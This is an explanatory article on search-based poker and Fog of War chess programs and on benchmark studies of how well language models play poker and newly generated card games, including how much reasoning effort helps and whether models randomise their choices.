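Libratus always searched to the end of the game, so it needed a detailed blueprint for the early rounds. Computing that blueprint took millions of core hours and terabytes of memory, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018). Pluribus, a 2019 program for six-player hold'em, stops its search earlier. A stopping point has no single correct value, so Pluribus gives it several, to cover different ways the players might continue. Brown's thesis slides put the cost of training Pluribus at under $150, compared with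 about $100,000 for Libratus, and Pluribus ran on 28 processor cores instead of 1,200. Pluribus beat a group of 15 top professionals over 10,000 hands, with one copy of the program and five humans at the table.

ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues published in 2020, uses search during training as well as in play. It converts a game of hidden information into an open game whose positions are beliefs. Brown's slides illustrate this with a player who holds one of 13 cards. The player announces a rule for all 13, such as "bet with everything except a 3", and a referee who can see the card bets or folds accordingly. If the referee bets, everyone knows that the card isn't a 3 and that each of the other 12 is equally likely.

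These public beliefs have definite values, unlike single cards or moves. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors game where scissors counts double, a player known to throw rock 80% of the time, and paper and scissors 10% each, loses an average of 0.6 per round, because the opponent will answer with paper. ReBeL learns such values by playing against itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions. In an open game, the two programs work in nearly the same way. Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. The same search method can therefore work in open games and in games with hidden information, provided the program can represent everyone's beliefs.

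### Fog of War chess

That condition is manageable in two-player hold'em, where the two players can together hold at most about 1.6 million combinations of cards. In Fog of War chess, a program might have to consider as many as 10¹⁸ positions. These include positions the player knows are false but the opponent might believe are real, positions the opponent might think the player believes are real, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two openings that have no obvious similarity but are connected by nine steps of this kind.

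Their program, Obscuro, cuts the chain short by dropping a position from its search if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled the position out. It then runs CFR on the remaining positions while extending the most promising lines, and evaluates their ends with Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine. Dropping positions can in principle lose something relevant, so Obscuro lacks the poker programs' guarantees.

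Obscuro is still superhuman. It won 16 games and lost 4 against the top-ranked human, and won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. Its strength during play comes entirely from search on an ordinary computer and Stockfish's evaluations. It took 85.1% of the points in 1,000 games against the previous best program, and still scored 55% against that program when using a crude evaluation that counted only pieces and visible squares.

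Zhang and Sandholm also measured the effect of thinking time directly by playing each version of Obscuro against one with half as much time. Each match had 10,000 games.

| Time per move | Score against half the time |
|---|---|
| ⅛ second | 56.4% |
| ¼ second | 56.5% |
| ½ second | 56.7% |
| 1 second | 54.0% |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% |
| 8 seconds | 52.4% |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% |

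Converted to Elo and added up, the gains from the 256-fold increase total about 240 points, more than half of which come from the first three doublings. Zhang and Sandholm note that ordinary chess programs also show diminishing returns. Their results show a clear gain from thinking under hidden information, but they did not run a matching test with all the pieces visible, so they cannot show whether the gain is as large as in the open game.

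In another test, Obscuro, which normally randomises among at most three moves, scored 70.2% against a version that could randomise among more. In theory, an equilibrium may require more randomising, but the calculated probabilities are only approximate, and many of the extra moves are probably mistakes.

### Searching without a complete map of the game

Obscuro needs the rules of the game and a list of every position that fits its observations. Newer work tries to remove both requirements. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek and Lisý, 2026) introduces LAMIR, which learns a simplified model of a game by playing it, then searches within that model. LAMIR recovered the exact structure of the game when it had enough capacity, and with less it learned a simplification that still improved trained players in large games.

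*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, August 2026) replaces the search tree with more training. When the program must decide, it trains its neural network further on the current situation, and it resets the network after the game. A second network generates hidden situations that fit what the player has seen, so the program never has to list them all.

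In Battleship, players using this method won more than 80% of their games against opponents without it. The opponents received the same amount of extra computing time but spent it on general training from the start of the game, so focusing on the situation at hand was a better use of that time. The win rate doesn't measure exploitability, though, which the researchers could calculate only in small games. There, extra training greatly improved weak strategies, but the safe version slightly worsened the best ones in Leduc Hold'em and Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that the safe version had too little time to converge and that errors in its estimates added noise.

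### More than two players

The guarantees behind these methods apply to two-player zero-sum games. With three players, an equilibrium strategy can lose even if everyone else plays one. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. All heads and all tails are both equilibria. A player who shows tails while the others show heads loses two chips, although each player's choice is part of an equilibrium. CFR could find either equilibrium, but a player using it wouldn't know which one the others had chosen.

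Several opponents can also work together, or one opponent's blunders can let another win. Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus at two-player poker partly to rule this out. Pluribus used the same algorithms and still beat strong humans at six-player poker, but that is an experimental result about poker, and Brown warns in his slides that an equilibrium "might not make sense to play" with more than two players. Games that reward cooperation pose the same problem, so the search programs for Hanabi and Diplomacy also have to predict what their partners will do.

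## Language models at full-scale poker

Libratus and DeepStack can only play poker. General language models have learned a good deal about the game from books and forums, and they can play whole hands of no-limit hold'em by writing out their reasoning and then naming an action. They are still much weaker than the search programs, but reasoning helps them considerably. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 big blinds per 100 hands to a near-equilibrium program, compared with 17.8 at the extra high reasoning setting.

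Those two scores come from a test that removes most of the luck. Contests between language models usually leave it in, so their rankings are much less reliable.

### Tournaments and luck

OpenAI's o3 won PokerBattle, a nine-model contest that the developer Max Pavlov built. It lasted 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. Each model started with $100,000 in play money, and the big blind was $20. TechRadar reported winnings of $36,691 for o3, $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok 4.

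o3's profit works out at 48 bb/100. Strong professionals win about 5, according to Provost and colleagues, so o3 must have had either very weak opponents or a lot of luck. It had at least one weak opponent, because Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole $100,000. The top three won $99,128 between them, almost exactly what Llama lost. Their order may therefore depend on who happened to hold good cards when Llama was betting heavily. o3 beat Claude by only $3,050, or about 150 big blinds, and one large pot could have reversed that.

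Vals AI replayed games in its 17-model contest and saw how much luck matters. One model won a 100-hand game but was eliminated early when the players changed seats. When the seats stayed the same and the cards changed, its final chip count varied widely. In one deal, several models each played the same pair of aces, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467.

To reduce the effect of luck, Vals AI had its first ten models play ten sets of cards in ten seating orders each. The final ranking still has some odd results, with GPT-5.1 seven places below the older GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 in first place but only narrowly ahead of models that cost a tenth as much to run. Game Arena's 900,000-hand tournament should have averaged out more of the luck, but it still only ranks different models.

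### The GTO Wizard test

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI (GTO stands for "game theory optimal"), a commercial program that calculates a near-equilibrium strategy as it plays. The program had previously beaten Slumbot, winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, held in 2018, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands.

Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt gave the model its cards, the betting so far and the legal actions, and asked for an action with a sentence or two of explanation. The models had no calculators or other tools.

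To adjust for luck, Provost and colleagues used a method called AIVAT. GPT-5.4 at extra high effort shows how it works. In actual chips, the model won 29.1 bb/100, which looks like a crushing victory over one of the world's best poker programs. AIVAT changes this figure in three steps:

1. It replaces the program's actual cards with an average over all the hands the program could have held, given how it played. This cuts GPT-5.4's result from 29.1 to 5.5.
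2. It estimates how much the model gained from being dealt better cards than average, including the shared cards on the table. This came to 9.6, which leaves −4.1.
3. It estimates how much the model gained from the program's random choices. A program that bluffs with a certain hand half the time might happen to bluff when the model is strong, for instance. This came to 13.8, which leaves −17.8.

Good and bad luck cancel out over enough hands, so the adjustment doesn't favour either side. It gives the same precision with about a tenth as many hands.

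The table gives results in bb/100. The true value of an adjusted score probably lies within two standard errors of it.

| Player | Adjusted score | Standard error | Actual chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
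| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | −58.7 |
| Folds every hand | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | −159.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
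| Acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |

A player who folds every hand loses only the forced bets. GPT-4 lost more than twice that amount, and GPT-4o and Grok 4 lost about as much as folding every hand would. GPT-5.3, released less than three years after GPT-4, lost 16, which is still about three times what a strong professional wins from ordinary opponents.

Later models have done slightly better. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested two of them against the same program with a plain prompt. GPT-5.5 at extra high effort lost 13.2 (standard error 2.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). Neither set of tests includes GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which are much stronger than GPT-5.5 at chess. In June 2026, GTO Wizard stated on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that it had tested every major language model and that none had won.

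Chess ratings can also be a poor guide to poker results. GPT-5.5 has the best plain-prompt score of any language model in these poker tests, but its chess rating on chessbenchllm's list is close to that of a player choosing moves at random, possibly because of illegal moves.

### How much thinking helps

GPT-5.4 provides the best evidence, because Provost and colleagues ran the same model with no reasoning and with extra high effort. Without reasoning, it did not do measurably better than folding every hand. Reasoning cut its loss by 39.7 bb/100 (margin of error about 24 to 55), or more than two thirds.

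The comparison may slightly understate the effect, because the prompt asked for a short explanation before the action, so even the "no reasoning" version could write a sentence or two first. The comparison also covers only one model. Provost and colleagues ran no matches with the cards face up, so the result doesn't show whether thinking helps more or less in poker than in an open version of the game.

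GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning lost 107.9, which was 90 points worse than the full GPT-5.4 at extra high effort. Mini is also a smaller model, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Switching off reasoning in the full model accounts for less than half of it.

Raising GPT-5.3's effort from high to extra high reduced its losses only slightly, from 18.2 to 16.0 bb/100, while the cost rose from $288 to $1,041. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of 8 to a gain of 12. To confirm a gain of 2, Provost and colleagues would have needed more than 20 times as many hands at both settings, at a cost of over $25,000. Gains from thinking may level off in poker as they did for some chess models, but this test was too small to show whether they do.

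Time spent per hand is also a poor predictor of how well a model plays. Grok 4 took nearly four minutes per hand and did about as well as folding, while Claude Opus 4.5 took ten seconds and lost 22.3.

Li and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning might even hurt. They argue that a model has to choose which principle to follow, such as the strength of its hand or the price of a call, and that considering more principles may make the choice harder. As evidence, they note that stronger models don't always score better with a plain prompt. For example, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below GPT-5.3.

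But those two models were only 1 or 2 bb/100 behind GPT-5.3, a gap smaller than the standard error of any of the three scores. The newest GPT model, GPT-5.5, did best. More importantly, Li and colleagues compared different models and never varied the effort setting of one. The GPT-5.4 results test their idea directly, and that model improved greatly with more reasoning. Reasoning beyond some point could still make play worse, but these scores are not evidence that it does.

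A badly designed test can also make thinking look useless. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested each model against Slumbot for only 100 hands and counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) as a check or call. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, failed to give a usable action 125 times out of 232, so more than half of its moves were the default check or call. The version trained to answer directly always gave a usable action. The results were also extremely noisy, with GPT-5-mini finishing 308 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of the larger GPT-5.

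### Misread cards

Some of the models' losses come from misreading their own cards. At extra high effort, GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for a "suited" hand, which is worth more because two cards of the same suit can more easily make a flush. Every language model that Provost and colleagues tested made this kind of error. Older models made worse ones, and GPT-4 once described three fives on the table as five of a kind.

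The notation is a likely cause of the suit errors. The models received the king of hearts and jack of spades as "KhJs", while poker players write "KJs" for a king and jack of the same suit. A model that drops the "h" could easily read the "s" for spades as "suited". In all five examples Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade, although only a quarter of the deck is spades. If this explanation is right, the errors have nothing to do with hidden information, and spelling out the suits would prevent many of them.

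Misread cards also make bluffing harder to study. The PokerBattle organisers recorded the models' reasoning for every decision, according to Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits*. TechRadar reported that the bluffs often came from misread hands rather than attempts to deceive. Counting every bet with a weak hand as deception would therefore include some mistakes.

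A model that judges its hand correctly may still play it badly. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that correctly judged that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised. They call this the "knowing-doing gap". It resembles Sobotka and colleagues' finding that models often fail to act on information they have.

Lin, Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 written explanations from each of five models, on a scale from 0 to 2. For using game theory instead of rules of thumb in Leduc Hold'em, it gave the reasoning model o4-mini 1.80 and itself 0.98. But o4-mini lost an average of 2.6 chips over 100 games against each of four poker programs, while GPT-4.1-mini won 14.0. That is too few games to show which model is better, but the results do mean that a good explanation is weak evidence of good play.

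### Help from rules, solvers and code

PokerSkill, the system that Li and colleagues built, is a scaffold, meaning software around a language model that supplies information or limits its choices. Before each decision, it does three things:

1. Ordinary code works out the facts, such as what kind of hand the model holds, what cards are on the table and how the betting has gone.
2. The code picks out the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. The library covers about 60 betting situations and 23 types of hand.
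3. The code works out which actions are reasonable, and the model chooses among them.

The third step gives each hand a budget for attack and another for defence. Both follow the formula

remaining budget = starting budget − total weight of earlier bets,

where a bet's weight grows with its size relative to the pot. The best possible hand has an unlimited budget, and a worthless one has none. A middling pair might be able to call one or two bets, after which the budget runs out and the code no longer recommends calling. This keeps the model from making a series of calls that each look reasonable but together cost too much.

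The table shows losses to GTO Wizard AI in bb/100, with standard errors in brackets.

| Player | Plain prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 13.2 (2.5) | 5.7 (2.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 (4.4) | 8.0 (2.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 (2.8) | 8.7 (6.4) |
| Rules without a language model | – | 13.2 (1.9) |

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did clearly better than either, so GPT-5.5 must contribute something when the rules leave it a choice. For the Claude models, the advantage over the rules alone could be luck. The rules-only player always took the first action on the list of reasonable ones. A better way of choosing, still without a language model, might have narrowed the gap.

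Li and colleagues ran each model only at its highest thinking setting, so they can't tell whether the scaffold makes thinking matter more or less. It could make thinking less necessary by doing part of the work in code, or more useful by ensuring that the model starts from the right facts.

PokerSkill does not run an equilibrium calculation during play, although such calculations informed its rules. Lin, Dai and colleagues built ToolPoker, which instead teaches a model to call a solver that uses CFR, the method behind Libratus. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 5,000 examples of expert reasoning with solver calls added, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the solver's actions.

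They tested it on Leduc Hold'em and on limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and is much simpler than no-limit. The figures are average chips won or lost over 100 games against each of four poker programs.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc Hold'em | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −73.0 | −121.6 |
| Trained to reason without a solver | −40.5 | −77.6 |
| Trained to call a solver | +6.8 | +45.0 |

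Lin, Dai and colleagues found that training without the solver made the model's explanations sound more professional, but the model still got basic quantities wrong, such as its chance of winning a hand. With the solver, it nearly matched the equilibrium programs, losing 3 chips to one and 5 to another. But the improvement comes mostly from the solver. The result shows that a language model can learn to use a poker program, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reasons about hidden cards.

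A model can also do its reasoning before the game starts. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker-playing programs and improve them in five stages. The programs then competed at six-player tables, and Claude 4 Sonnet's came first. The best programs tended to play a balanced or aggressive game, while the weaker ones were more defensive. *CodeClash* (2025), a test of software engineering, uses the same poker engine.

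A program has two advantages over a language model that plays each hand itself. It can read cards without error, and it can bluff exactly one time in six by drawing a random number. But a good score in this contest also takes programming skill. Kumar and colleagues also compared different models rather than varying the thinking budget.

### Keeping notes on opponents

The models that faced GTO Wizard AI had no record of earlier hands, so they couldn't learn its habits. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) tested whether language models learn an opponent's habits when they can keep notes.

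Three copies of Claude Sonnet played 100 hands together in each of 20 sessions. In half of the sessions, they could write notes and read them in later hands. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without. The players with notes soon began to describe their opponents and then to make predictions, such as that an opponent who bets and then checks is probably weak. One noted that an opponent named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the third round of betting. It later raised three times in a row with a nine and a six, and the opponent folded.

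Lin and Hou counted bluffs that a player made because it expected a particular opponent to fold. These occurred in 18.2% of hands with notes and advice, in 11.6% with notes alone, and in none without notes. Ordinary bluffs occurred in 14 to 25% of hands in all four groups.

The figure of zero is weak evidence that players without memory failed to understand their opponents. The researchers had language models judge each player's understanding from its notes, and they did not let the players without memory write any. Those players might have formed some view of their opponents without recording it.

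The notes weren't very accurate either. Only 31 of 56 descriptions were right about how an opponent differed from the other players, a result that random guessing could produce. Stronger descriptions did tend to go with more unusual behaviour. But all the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to notice.

The players with notes followed a standard opening strategy 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without. Lin and Hou interpret the difference as deliberate exploitation of opponents. But everyone at a table had the same access to notes, so the players' gains and losses cancelled out. Testing whether notes help a player win would require players with notes to face players without them.

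### Predictable play

GTO Wizard AI's fixed strategy also hides a weakness in the models. When GPT-5.3 has posted the big blind and faces a raise, it raises again only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold to that second raise unless they had a very strong hand. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to the pattern, so it keeps responding as though GPT-5.3 could be bluffing.

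This is a frequency mistake, so the GTO Wizard test doesn't penalise it. Thinking improved GPT-5.4's result by 39.7 bb/100, which therefore shows that it helped the model avoid value mistakes, but not whether it made the model harder to exploit. Provost and colleagues suspect that all the language models they tested are highly exploitable because they randomise too little, but they did not test this by training an opponent to beat them.

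The blog post *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, by weyxie, describes an informal experiment on exploitability, using simplified games based on the last betting round of a poker hand. The tests measured how much a model lost against an equilibrium opponent, how much it lost against an opponent who adapted to it, and how well it could find the best reply to a fixed strategy.

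Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all did badly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet and Opus came close to equilibrium and did well on all three measures, even as the games became more complicated. Haiku, the smallest model, still did badly. weyxie reports that the stronger models improved with more thinking, but that opponent modelling might be harder to improve. weyxie attributes their weaker play in full poker to a lack of expertise and confusing training data.

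weyxie also dismisses tests against near-equilibrium opponents because doing reasonably well in them isn't very hard. GPT-5.4's results don't support that objection, since without reasoning it did about as badly as a player who folds every hand. But weyxie is right that these tests miss predictable play, which the toy games are designed to detect. The post gives no scores or numbers of trials, so it is only suggestive evidence that thinking makes a model harder to exploit.

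## Newly generated card games with known solutions

Nobody has calculated an exact equilibrium for full no-limit hold'em, so even the best poker test compares language models with an approximation. GENSTRAT, a system that Shadarevian and colleagues released in May 2026, generates much smaller betting games. The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games in their test, so they can check a model's moves in those games against the solution. They have since tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest models rarely make a costly move in the solved games, although some of them lose heavily at full-scale poker.

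### How the games are made

Each game is a series of phases, such as dealing, paying an ante (a forced payment into the pot), peeking at cards, betting and comparing hands. A program picks the features at random and writes the rulebook from the same structure that runs the game. Many of these games are poor, so the program plays each one 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if players average more than ten moves each, if one seat wins more than 65% of the playthroughs that have a winner, or if too many of the rules hardly ever matter. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 that differed from each other as much as possible.

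One of the 50 games uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Two players each start with 10 chips, pay 3 into the pot and receive three cards. A player whose cards all share a suit, which happens one time in seven, secretly sees one of the opponent's cards. In the first betting round, a player can bet any number of their remaining chips. If the game goes on to a second round, each player may first peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it. Both players then draw a card, and bets in this round are 1 chip.

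After the betting, further rules can move chips between the players or swap some of their cards. The higher total then wins the pot. Jacks count 11, queens 12 and kings 13, but each king takes 3 points off its owner's total, so it is worth the same as a ten. A pair of jacks adds 3 points.

The paid peek is a waste of money. Only two cards remain in the deck after the deal, so the draw empties it, and each player can then work out that the opponent holds every card they can't see. To spot this, a model has to follow the consequences of rules it has never seen, and knowing poker doesn't help.

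The rulebooks run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, and 34 of them had wording defects, mostly missing details. But both players read the same text, and excluding the affected games one group at a time changed the models' rankings only slightly.

### Five measures of complexity

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated five scores for each game by simulating play between simple programs:

- State space counts the information sets that players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
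- Temporal contingency is the extent to which the choice between moves depends on unseen cards, the opponent's strategy and the player's own later decisions.
- Opponent dependence is how much the difference in value between moves changes from one opponent to another.
- Precision is how much a player loses by choosing a neighbouring move, such as a slightly smaller bet, over the best one.
- Information is how much a search program loses if it ignores its own cards.

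Hidden information raises a game's temporal contingency, even when the game involves no planning. Suppose a player guesses how a hidden coin has landed, winning a chip if right and losing one if wrong. Both guesses are equally good on average, and the result depends entirely on whether the guess matches the coin. This game gets the maximum score of 1, although it has only one move.

The information score measures what a player's own cards are worth to them. The loss from hidden information depends instead on what the player would gain by seeing the opponent's cards, and none of the five scores isolates that loss.

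### The tournament

Nine models played in April and May, and three more joined in September. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, for a total of 20,206 pairs of matches. The matches were short. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 2.4 decisions per match.

A model's rating is the number of chips it wins per game compared with the average model. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 (+0.64), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both +0.63), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 (both +0.45). These six are too close to rank with confidence. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, came last with −2.56.

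The gap between first and last place grew from 3.3 chips on all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. Shadarevian and colleagues defined "hardest" by weighting the five scores to bring out differences between models, which makes some widening inevitable. When they set the weights using half the games and tested them on the other half, the gap was still 5.2. But some of the increase comes from higher stakes. After an adjustment for the typical size of wins and losses in each game, the gap on the hardest games was 1.35 times the overall gap, compared with 1.7 times before it.

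The ratings also predicted results in ten new games, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. The strongest models' lead was no smaller in games unlike Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em, the two standard miniature versions of poker, so memory of poker is unlikely to explain the ranking. However, because the ranking compares different models, it can't show what thinking contributes.

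### The thinking-budget test

To isolate the effect of thinking, Shadarevian and colleagues tested four model families at low and high reasoning effort. The low- and high-effort versions played the same deals against the same opponent, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the weaker Gemma 4 31B.

| Model family | Gain from high effort (chips per game) | 95% interval | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 |
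| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 |

Models in all four families won more at high effort, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant. That gain comes from three games, too few to show how much it would vary from game to game, so the narrow interval is probably misleading. If effort made no difference, all four results would still be positive about one time in 16.

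The average gain over all 260 pairs is about 0.29 chips per game. The top six models in the tournament were within 0.27 chips of each other, so a gain of that size would matter if it held up in a larger test.

An earlier version of the paper reported 620 pairs and significant gains in two families. The researchers later dropped the matches for nine of the games after finding that the software had loaded a default variant instead of the intended game. Those matches may still be informative, because the low- and high-effort versions presumably played the same wrong game. The test is at best moderate evidence that thinking helps with hidden cards.

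It also has no version with the cards face up. The closest comparison is gg-bench, a set of generated games from Verma and colleagues that are mostly open, but it compared different models, so it can't show whether thinking helps less when cards are hidden.

### Play against an exact equilibrium

Ten models played both seats of the 27 solved games against an equilibrium strategy. The five most advanced models broke even, which is the best possible average result against an equilibrium when playing both seats. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

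Shadarevian and colleagues also scored 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of these games. For each move, they calculated how many chips it gave up compared with the best move, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing in 99.1% of its decisions, and in more than 98% even in the hardest third of the games. Most of the other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% in those harder games. The weakest models lost more chips by calling bets with poor hands than through any other kind of mistake.

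These results cover the easier part of the test. Most of the 23 unsolved games are too large to solve on a single machine, and they include many of the games on which the models' performance differs most.

### Does it matter that models rarely randomise?

GPT-6 Astra plays almost perfectly by this measure but does not randomise as an equilibrium player would. Shadarevian and colleagues found the points in the solved games where every equilibrium strategy chooses randomly between two or more moves, and gave each model the same prompt ten times at each point. Astra gave more than one answer at only 9% of these points.

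The two findings are compatible because a player who always picks one of the moves that an equilibrium mixes gets only the frequencies wrong, and loses nothing by this against an equilibrium opponent. The researchers calculated that an opponent who knew the models' habits would gain about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra's play at these points, 0.06 from the top models on average, and 0.13 from the weakest.

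Those numbers are lower than the models' full exploitability, because the calculation assumes the model plays the equilibrium everywhere else. They also come from games with hidden cards, where the random deal helps disguise predictable play.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a game without cards, where nothing disguises predictable play. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match. In each cell below, the first number is Row's prize and the second is Column's.

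| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns on average

from Left: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

from Right: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

These are equal when p is one half, whatever the value of k. Row should therefore play Top half the time even if the prize for Top and Left is huge. Column should respond to a bigger prize by playing Left only 1/k of the time.

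When k was 8 and reasoning was on, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row. Human players made the same mistake in an earlier experiment, choosing Top 96% of the time. A Column player who knew this could always play Right and earn almost 2, about 30% more than the 1.5 earned at equilibrium.

The errors often came after a model had found the equilibrium. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies, and in all of them the model calculated the right mix, then argued for a single choice. One reply included the words "But since I have to pick one".

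More thinking also made the models less random. In a separate task, Foster told them to choose between two options with given probabilities, such as one third and two thirds. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8's choices were off by an average of 9.1 percentage points. With reasoning, the error rose to 18.4 points, because Qwen3.8 picked the likelier option every time the odds were unequal. Extra thinking can therefore reduce value mistakes while increasing frequency mistakes. In weyxie's informal experiment, by contrast, thinking made models harder to exploit, but the games were based on poker hands, where the cards supply some of the randomness.

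When Foster told the models which probabilities to use, a random-number tool cut the average error to 3 points or less for all six. In the Row and Column game, the models could choose whether to use the tool, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions with k at 4 or 8. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it most of the time, and Foster found no statistically significant way to exploit either. An opponent could gain 4% to 14% against the other four.

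### Writing down the whole strategy

A model that can't choose at random might still be able to state the right probabilities. Nie and colleagues asked for these probabilities by showing models a table of payoffs and having them write out a mixed strategy for each player. An answer counted as correct if its exploitability was below 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model succeeded if any of four attempts was correct. The study describes three regimes, which are different ways that models succeed or fail.

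Qwen3.5-9B, the small model used in most of the tests, recalled the answers to famous games but solved only 34% of unnamed tables with two moves per side. Always choosing the single safest move for each player would have solved 72%. Showing the model three worked examples cut its success rate to 10%, perhaps because it tried to copy them.

The second regime is approximate calculation, which the model could learn. After training on solved games with two or three moves per side, it solved 61% of games with five, up from 2%. Counting only first attempts, it solved 33%. Another version was trained without the solutions and rewarded only for low exploitability. It averaged 37% across training runs, which ranged from 14% to 58%.

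In the last regime, at around 12 moves per side, the trained model's solve rate fell to about 1%. Nie and colleagues tested whether the size of the table caused this by hiding a three-move game inside a 12-move one. When they added moves so bad that a sensible player would rule them out, the model solved 95% of the games. When they filled the extra space with random payoffs instead, it solved 6%. This suggests the model could handle a large table, but not one in which many of the moves mattered.

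Invalid output can't fully explain this collapse, which Nie and colleagues call an output failure because some versions of the model couldn't write a valid list of 12 probabilities. A version trained to write out its working gave a valid list 93% of the time but still solved only 4% of the 12-move games. The study compares kinds of training on a small model and doesn't vary the thinking budget, so it doesn't show how a frontier model would do with more time to think.

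### Reasoning about the opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues also tested what a model gains from knowing its opponent's strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B wrote programs to play the games, and other models played against these programs. Only some matches included the opponent's program and a plain description of what it did in the model's prompt.

Seeing the program's strategy raised the models' winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30). In five solved games, the researchers also scored results from 0, for the worst possible reply to the program, to 1, for the best, though luck could push a score above 1. When shown the strategy, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 with or without it. The stronger models could find the best reply to a strategy once they knew it, but they did not work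 out the strategy on their own.

The models' written reasoning shows the same pattern. Another language model graded the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Careful reasoning about the player's own hand was correlated with higher winnings in games where the hand mattered most, as was planning ahead in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no such correlation in games with high opponent dependence. These correlations don't prove that better reasoning caused the higher winnings.

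The models also had little chance to learn about their opponents. Each match was a single deal with two or three decisions, and the models kept no memory of earlier matches. A model therefore mostly had to rely on its initial assumptions about its opponent.

A model can work out the equilibrium of a game and still lose chips, as happened in a game with only a jack, a queen and a king. Both players know who holds the queen, so the player with the queen knows that an opponent who bets has either the jack or the king. At equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in 13. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out. But most models in the tournament hardly ever bluffed, so GPT-5.4 did well by folding the queen. Llama always called with the queen, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama. Astra's rating for this game was −0.95,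 although it came first overall.

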